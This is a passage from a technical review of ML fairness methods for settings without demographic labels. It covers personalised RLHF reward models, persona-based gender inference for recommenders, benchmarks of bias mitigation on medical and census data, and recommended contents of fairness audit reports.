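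PAFO improved on P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets. On DSP, PAFO's majority accuracy was 78.72%, slightly below the 78.98% for the penalty for uneven results and the 78.76% for the single reward model. But its minority accuracy was 5 points higher than the penalty's and 43 points higher than the single reward model's.

The gains on Personal-LLM come from only 300 test comparisons, 20 for each of the 15 minority users. PAFO got roughly 225 right, P-RLHF 211 and simple reweighting 220. The researchers also tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for minority examples, and chose the one that best preserved majority accuracy. A larger weight might have helped the minority more, though perhaps with a greater loss of majority accuracy. PAFO's lead over reweighting is therefore less certain than its lead over ordinary personalisation.

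The combined student model lost much of what the specialists had learned. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist predicted 86.7% of the minority's choices but only 74.5% of the majority's. The student kept less than a third of that specialist's advantage over P-RLHF for the minority. On DSP, it kept a little over a third. The DSP minority specialist was no use for the majority, predicting only 49.4% of its choices.

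Zhao and colleagues did not train a chatbot with PAFO or ask real people whether its answers suited them.

### Rare tastes and disadvantaged groups

PAFO needs no demographic data, but its training requires preference-group labels. These were easy to obtain in the experiments because the researchers assigned the styles in DSP themselves and could calculate how any simulated user in Personal-LLM would judge any pair of answers. Real users seldom compare the same answers, so a company would have to estimate which users share tastes. People who choose inconsistently might then look like a minority with unusual preferences.

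Having rare tastes is also different from being demographically disadvantaged. Suppose a reward model is 90% accurate for users with common tastes and 70% accurate for the 15% of users with rare ones. If 10% of demographic group A and 20% of an equally large group B have rare tastes, accuracy is 88% for A and 86% for B. The 20-point gap between users with common and rare tastes therefore produces a 2-point gap between the demographic groups. Raising accuracy for rare tastes to 75% would reduce the gap between A and B to 1.5 points. If rare tastes were equally common in both groups, the same improvement would help them equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.

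Conversely, most members of a disadvantaged group may like the same kind of answer as everyone else but get worse answers because the chatbot handles their dialect badly. Their support rate would be high, so PAFO would count them as part of the majority and give them no special attention.

### Giving priority to the worst-served group

Other methods apply worst-case training to preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the developer knows each person's group and can name it in the prompt. The method shares its initials, GRPO, with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that has nothing to do with fairness between users. It trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, to achieve

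min over π of max over α of Σ α_g · L_g(π),

where π is the chatbot, L_g is its average loss for group g, and the weights α_g add up to 1. During training, a group's weight grows as its losses accumulate, so the chatbot learns more from the groups it serves worst.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this method on Gemma 2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The task was to rank each country's most popular answer above a randomly chosen alternative. Compared with ordinary preference training, the method improved results for the worst-served country and made losses more even across countries. The two countries that gained the most weight were already behind before preference training, so the imbalance did not come only from the number of examples. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers little benefit when groups are equally large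 and equally hard to learn. It also treats each country as having one opinion, so an Egyptian who disagrees with most other Egyptians does not benefit.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't need to know anyone's group. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, infers the groups from people's choices:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with a reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
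3. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. Train one chatbot for everyone, at each step raising the average reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

In tests with two equally large groups of simulated users, the method put everyone in the correct group after four rounds. The finished chatbot's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60% by the other's, compared with 56% and 52% when a single reward model was used. GPT-4 judged the answers to only 50 test prompts.

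A single chatbot has to compromise when users' tastes conflict. Suppose 90 of 100 users prefer brief answers and the other 10 prefer longer ones. If the chatbot gives brief answers a share p of the time, it satisfies the 90 with a share p of its answers and the 10 with a share 1 − p. Maximising the lower of these shares gives p = 0.5. The minority is then satisfied half the time, rather than never as under a majority vote, but the average number of satisfied users falls from 90 to 50. A personalised model could in principle satisfy all 100.

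Rewards are also hard to compare between groups. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would not change that model's predictions. But it could change which group appears to have the lowest reward, and therefore which group training prioritises.

### When the minority is very small

Worst-case training needs a good reward model for the minority, which is hard to build from a handful of people. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% before its results approached parity with the majority. Their alternative assumes that different groups have some tastes in common. It describes group u's preferences as

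θ_u = B · w_u,

where B is a set of shared traits that the model learns from everyone and w_u says how much each trait matters to the group. The minority's data then have to determine only a few weights.

In one test, the majority preferred short film reviews and the minority preferred reviews that were both short and positive. In another, everyone wanted correct answers to maths problems, but the majority preferred brief answers and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The table shows the average score of the chatbot's answers, judged by the minority's preferences.

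| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the film reviews, sharing helped most when the minority was smallest. On the maths problems, sharing had its largest advantage when the minority was 5%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority was 15%, perhaps because there was then enough data to learn the minority's preferences separately. Both methods scored well below a chatbot trained on the true preferences, which reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that the developer already knew the groups, and finding a 1% minority from its choices alone would be harder.

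### A separate reward model for each cluster

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approach called preference-aware RLHF. It represents each person by the average embedding of the answers they chose and the length of those answers, then sorts people into clusters with k-means. Each cluster gets its own reward model, so one cluster's preferences can't override another's.

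They tested it on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The group that had been best served gained 7.3 points, while the other two gained 27.6 and 32.8.

The improvement in accuracy is large, but the single reward model started below the 50% that random guessing would give. The experiment shows that mixing conflicting tastes can make a simple reward model fail. It does not show what happens when one taste is rare, because Gopinadh and colleagues gave each group 20 raters, although they describe one as the majority and the others as minorities. The test set held only about 240 comparisons, or roughly 80 per group, so the margin of error on the final gap is about 14 points.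 The clusters matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

### Guessing users' traits with several personas

Methods based on taste leave demographic gaps to chance. Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, target them directly by guessing each user's gender. Their system recommends films or music:

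1. A language model invents several personas with different backgrounds, professions and views.
2. Taking on each persona in turn, it guesses the user's gender from the films they have watched or the music they have played, and gives a reason.
3. It then summarises the guesses and reasons.
4. Training splits the user's embedding into a part S that carries information about gender and a part P that carries the user's other tastes.
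5. The recommender uses only P.

The objective behind the split is to minimise

−I(S; A) + I(S; P) − I(P; R | S),

where A is gender, R is the user's record of films or music, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Training thus puts what it can learn about gender into S, keeps S and P distinct, and preserves in P what is useful for recommendations. Because the true gender is missing, the personas' guesses take its place. The system also learns how often each persona mistakes one gender for the other.

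To measure success, the researchers trained a separate model to predict users' real gender from P. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, its AUC fell from 0.716 with an ordinary recommender to 0.597, and the share of relevant films among the top 20 recommendations barely changed. On the music dataset, the AUC fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, and the recommender found 11% fewer of the items users went on to choose. These figures are for the simpler of two recommenders. With the other, the AUC fell less on both datasets. The method also reduced differences between women's and men's recommendations more than competing methods did, but the competing methods that normally need real gender labels were given cluster numbers instead.

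The personas' majority vote correctly identified the gender of 76% of film users and 72% of music users, far better than clustering. But judging by the scores for random guessing, between 70% and 75% of users in each dataset had the same gender, so always guessing that gender would have been nearly as accurate for films and about as accurate for music.

The guesses also rest on stereotypes. In the published examples, Disney films and romances marked a user as female, and Indiana Jones and *Men in Black* marked one as male, so men who love musicals are especially likely to be misclassified. The correction for mistakes assumes that all users of the same gender are equally likely to be misclassified, which these examples contradict. The personas also all run on Llama 3 8B, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

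People may object to the guessing even when it is accurate. Xin and colleagues present anonymous platforms as a natural use for their system, but people may choose such platforms because they don't want to reveal who they are. The method also goes further than an audit that reports only group totals, because training requires a guess and a written explanation for every user. The company can delete these after training, and the recommender doesn't use them once it is running. The researchers list the choice of language model and the assumption about mistakes as limitations, but not the harm of guessing.

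### What happens to a new user

A new user has no personal embedding or record of choices, so P-RLHF gives them the shared embedding e₀, which reflects the tastes of the training users as a whole. In the summarisation test, the model used with e₀ wrote long summaries, which the majority preferred. A new user with a rare preference therefore still gets responses suited to the majority.

Learning from choices corrects this, but more slowly for unusual users. Suppose 10% of users like detailed answers, and everyone chooses their preferred style 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after a new user has chosen one detailed answer, the odds that they like detail are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2) = 0.44, a probability of 31%. A second detailed choice raises it to 64%. The service should therefore switch to detailed answers only after two such choices, while a user with the common taste gets suitable answers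 from the start. If only 1% of users liked detail, it would take four choices. Users who get several bad answers may leave before then.

PAFO was trained and tested on the same users, so its results don't establish how well it would serve new ones. Zhao and colleagues varied how many of a user's earlier choices the model was given. Going from none to one helped much more than going from one to two, which suggests even a short history is valuable. But these users still had embeddings from training, which a new user would lack.

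Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, model each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic reward functions learned from other people, so a new user's choices only have to determine the weights. With ten responses from each user, people preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. That average doesn't show how people with rare tastes fared. If nobody in the training data had tastes similar to a new user's, there may be no combination of the basic functions that describes that user's tastes well.

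A service can also ask new users what they like. P-RLHF can read a written description of a user's preferences alongside the shared embedding. Li and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries who described themselves and their preferences. GPT-4o, role-playing each user, judged P-RLHF's answers at least as good as those of an ordinarily trained model given the same descriptions in 62% to 66% of cases. The comparison covered only 20 users, half of them new to the model, and the combined figure doesn't show how well P-RLHF did for the new users. The descriptions also included demographic details, which could bring back the stereotypes of implicit personalisation. Asking "Do you prefer brief or detailed answers?" avoids that risk, and people with rare tastes can answer it as easily as anyone else.

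## How well corrections hold up, and what an audit should report

Researchers who propose a correction for unfairness usually test it against a few other methods on datasets they choose themselves. Results are much less encouraging in benchmarks, which compare many methods on the same data under the same rules.

### Census, student and hospital records

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute in each. Two datasets cover public health insurance and employment in California, one covers law school admissions, and one covers hospital readmissions of people with diabetes. To simulate wrong guesses about sex, the researchers flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They trained every classifier ten times at each probability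 and measured fairness using the original sex labels.

| Type of classifier | Consistently good | Notable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (2) | None | Fairness varied with the noise on three datasets |
| Uses recorded sex (7) | Sample reweighting, exponentiated gradient reduction | One was unfair on every dataset at every noise level |
| Built for noisy labels (3) | Private learning | The other two were inaccurate on every dataset |
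| Uses no group labels (2) | Adversarial reweighting | Worst-case training was inaccurate on two datasets |

Methods built for noisy labels therefore had no general advantage when labels were noisy. On three datasets, Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial reweighting was about as fair as the methods that use data on sex, but it left a gap on the employment data.

The study's fairness score averages the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates between groups, and these can cancel out. If a classifier's true positive rate were 10 percentage points lower for women than for men, and its false positive rate 10 points higher, it would get a perfect score of zero.

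Most methods stayed fair even at a noise level of 0.5, where the recorded sex is no better than a coin flip. Part of their success may come from leaving sex out. The ordinary classifiers received sex as an input, while adversarial reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction did not use it when classifying people. The comparison has no ordinary classifier that leaves sex out.

### Medical images

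Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten medical datasets, including X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images and brain scans. They trained over 7,000 models and gave the true group labels to every method that needed them. No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the AUC gap, even when they tested the models on data from another source. SWAD, which ignores groups during training, ranked highest for overall and worst-group AUC.

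The statistical test can detect only large and consistent advantages. It compares average ranks, and the smallest significant difference for k methods on N comparisons is

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) = 3.22 × √(11 × 12/(6 × 20)) ≈ 3.4,

where q is a standard constant and 20 is the number of dataset-attribute pairs in the benchmark. A method would have to rank 3.4 places above ordinary training on average, out of 11. The benchmark shows that no correction is reliably much better, but some may still help in particular cases.

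Group labels made a significant difference in choosing between ordinary models. Choosing the model with the highest AUC for the worst-served group gave that group better results than choosing by overall AUC, without significantly lowering overall AUC.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested two methods that don't need group labels, adversarial reweighting and Just Train Twice. Neither beat simply repeating scans from smaller groups until all groups are the same size, which does need group labels. Both seemed to do worse and were less well calibrated. Wrong diagnosis labels may be partly responsible, since these methods give extra weight to scans the model appears to misclassify. The software that supplied the "no finding" labels for MIMIC-CXR had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of only 54.3% against radiologists'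 labels.

A newer benchmark largely confirms these results. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested 13 alternatives to well-tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets, two of them medical, and found that most did not reliably beat it. They single out RandAugment as an exception. It randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and doesn't need group labels.

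| Dataset and groups | Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, by age | Ordinary training | 88.35 | 84.67 | 4.11 |
| HAM10000, by age | RandAugment | 89.09 | 84.67 | 4.99 |
| HAM10000, by age | Bias Mimicking | 89.54 | 86.49 | 3.04 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, by skin type | Ordinary training | 89.74 | 88.39 | 2.92 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, by skin type | RandAugment | 91.29 | 90.15 | 2.51 |
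| Fitzpatrick17k, by skin type | Bias Mimicking | 91.02 | 89.93 | 2.34 |

In Tan and colleagues' results, RandAugment widened the gap in accuracy or AUC on five of the seven datasets, though mostly by little, which contradicts their claim that it consistently narrows gaps. It raised the worst-served group's score on six datasets and left it unchanged on the seventh, so it is better described as helping everyone. Bias Mimicking, a sampling method that uses group labels, did well on both skin datasets but reduced accuracy on some photographs of people.

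Many methods succeeded on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, but not on datasets of people. Yang and colleagues, who compared 20 methods, explain that different kinds of imbalance need different remedies. Waterbirds has a misleading correlation between background and species, whereas they classify the problem in MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset, as uneven group sizes. Good results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on chest X-rays.

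### Choosing a label-free method needs labels

A hospital without group labels might choose the label-free method with the best published results, but it would need labels to find out whether the method works on its own patients. The published results come from data with labels, and most of the measures that Wang and colleagues list for scoring such methods, including worst-group accuracy, can't be computed without knowing people's groups. Ghosh and colleagues add that the hospital would need labels again to monitor the classifier, because performance may change over time.

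Choosing a method's settings raises the same problem. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, measure the cost with a "price of unawareness":

best worst-group accuracy under any tested settings / worst-group accuracy under the settings with the highest average accuracy.

On Waterbirds, the version of Just Train Twice with the highest average accuracy scored 44.5% for the worst-served group, about the same as ordinary training's 44.9%. The best version would have reached about 60%, which is 1.36 times as high. The validation photographs contained the same misleading backgrounds as the training data, so models that relied on the background scored better on average.

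*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that every method it compared needed group labels for this choice. It also found that giving more weight to rarer classes, which requires no group labels in training, beat Just Train Twice by 2.1 points on average.

Developers can sometimes choose good settings with few or no group labels. Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice still worked well when they cut the group-labelled validation set to a tenth or a twentieth of its size. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) chooses settings by performance on discovered clusters, which helps only if the clusters reflect the groups that matter. Lahoti and colleagues chose settings by overall AUC alone, which requires no group labels.

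Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid the choice with TAB, a method that has no extra settings. It trains an ordinary model and records the loss for every example throughout training. It then splits each class into two clusters by loss history, repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a new model. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 55.9%, compared with 68.5% for a method that used group labels. On photographs of celebrities, it reached 40.0%, far below the 85.7% possible with labels. TAB removes one use of group labels, but the researchers still needed them to measure how well it worked.

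### An audit with hidden labels

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examines how missing labels affect an audit's recommendation. Each simulated audit used US census data to predict something such as income or employment, then recommended one of five methods:

- ordinary training
- reweighing, which uses group labels to give some people more weight
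- feature mixing, which blends records from different states and years
- protected-group mixing, which blends records using group labels
- threshold optimisation, which sets separate thresholds for each group to equalise odds

Tomar ran the audits with every label available, then hid between 20% and 100% of the labels from the methods. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. Several methods performed so similarly that small random differences often determined which one was recommended.

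The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a new seed also changed which people were in the sample, while hiding labels did not. A rerun on the same people would probably have changed fewer recommendations, so the effect of missing labels might then have been noticeable.

With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but some of those changes came from an alphabetical rule for breaking ties. The ties arose because reweighing gave everyone the same weight and protected-group mixing had no groups to mix, which made both methods identical to ordinary training. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%. An organisation without labels could therefore train the same model three times and believe it had compared three methods.

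Tomar hid group labels only from the methods, and always used the true labels to calculate gaps and choose the best method. A hospital without labels could not do either, so these results don't show that an audit can manage without them.

### Levelling down in practice

In Tomar's audits, threshold optimisation narrowed the equalised-odds gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points. It also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination, which the correction was meant to help. Part of that loss arose because the method was designed to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. But balanced accuracy also fell, by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served combination.

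Equalised odds can cause this when the scores separate sick from healthy patients less well in group B than in group A. If raising group B's sensitivity would also raise its false alarms, the developer can equalise the groups only by lowering group A's sensitivity or raising false alarms for both.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with chest X-rays. They increased the penalty for unequal error rates in three methods until the gaps disappeared, but AUC fell sharply and no group benefited. Any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity.

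Narrowing one fairness gap can also widen another. When Parikh and colleagues removed group information from a model's embeddings on US income data, the gap in demographic parity fell from about 0.39 to 0.05, but the gap in equalised odds rose from about 0.28 to 0.40 and AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79. An audit that reported only demographic parity would have shown only the improvement.

Corrections can improve fairness without levelling down. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* found that corrections on hospital records improved fairness while keeping AUC within 0.01 of the original. The only notable drop was in one dataset, where a measure combining precision and sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

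### What an audit report should contain

Tomar proposes nine items for an audit report, including the methods compared, the rule for choosing between them and how often a rerun changes the result. Some have a legal precedent. New York City's law on automated hiring tools already requires audits to state the source of their data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and results for combinations of sex and race. Together with the earlier evidence on guessed groups, Tomar's findings suggest that a report should contain at least six things:

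- **Where the group labels came from.** Self-reported race, race guessed from a surname and an invented user's name are different kinds of evidence.
- **The error rate of any guesses, by group.** An overall error rate can hide the fact that most wrong guesses concern one group, or patients whose disease the classifier missed.
- **An interval for every gap.** *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* reports an AUC gap between the sexes of 0.027 after one correction and 0.003 after another. The intervals, −0.018 to 0.073 and −0.044 to 0.049, overlap so much that they don't show which correction is better.
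- **A rerun baseline.** In Parikh and colleagues' data on US communities and crime, ordinary training produced equalised-odds gaps from 0.18 to 0.23 when only the seed changed.
- **Results for intersecting groups.** When a method in Tomar's audits narrowed a gap by race or sex, results for combinations of the two got worse in 69.9% of cases. Random reruns of ordinary training produced the same pattern in 55.0%, so this item needs a baseline too.
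- **Absolute performance beside each gap.** Otherwise readers can't recognise levelling down.

An audit should calculate confidence intervals by patient rather than by image. The chest X-ray test data that Lotfinia and colleagues used include 8,446 images of 2,082 Black patients, or about four images each. If all four images of a patient always gave the same result, the true margin of error would be twice the one calculated as if the images were independent. An audit should also report results separately for each hospital. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, so in a pooled comparison a difference between hospitals could look like one between ethnic groups.

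Suppose the hospital in the running example has bought its chest X-ray classifier and has no race records. It guesses the race of its 1,000 sick patients from surnames and addresses, then asks 200 of them, 100 from each group, for their actual race. Suppose also that a chat provider sends 1,000 requests to its assistant in standard English and again in a dialect, and gets good answers to 90% and 80%. Their reports might look like this:

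| Item | Chest X-ray classifier | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of group labels | Guesses for 1,000 patients, self-reports for 200 | Invented users. Real users: cannot be filled in |
| Error rate of guesses | 20% in each group, estimated from the 200 | Not needed for invented users. Real users: cannot be filled in |
| Gap and 95% margin | 20 ± 9 points from corrected guesses, 20 ± 11 from self-reports | 10 ± 3 points between the versions. Real users: cannot be filled in |
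| Rerun baseline | Retraining: cannot be filled in, because the hospital can't retrain the classifier | Difference between two runs of the standard English requests |
| Intersecting groups | Race and sex: margin of about 15 points with 50 patients in each combination. Very small groups: cannot be filled in | Dialect combined with typical women's and men's names. Groups without a recognisable cue: cannot be filled in |
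| Absolute performance | Sensitivity of 0.90 and 0.70. Specificity by race: cannot be filled in, because the hospital asked only sick patients | 90% and 80% good answers |

The hospital's guesses add little. The 200 self-reports alone give a margin of 11 points. Adding guesses for everyone reduces it to about 9, and only if wrong guesses are unrelated to missed diagnoses. The hospital should therefore report the self-reported result first and give the corrected guesses as a supplement.

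The chat provider's 10-point gap is between two ways of writing. Without data on who uses the dialect, it can't be treated as a gap between groups of real users.
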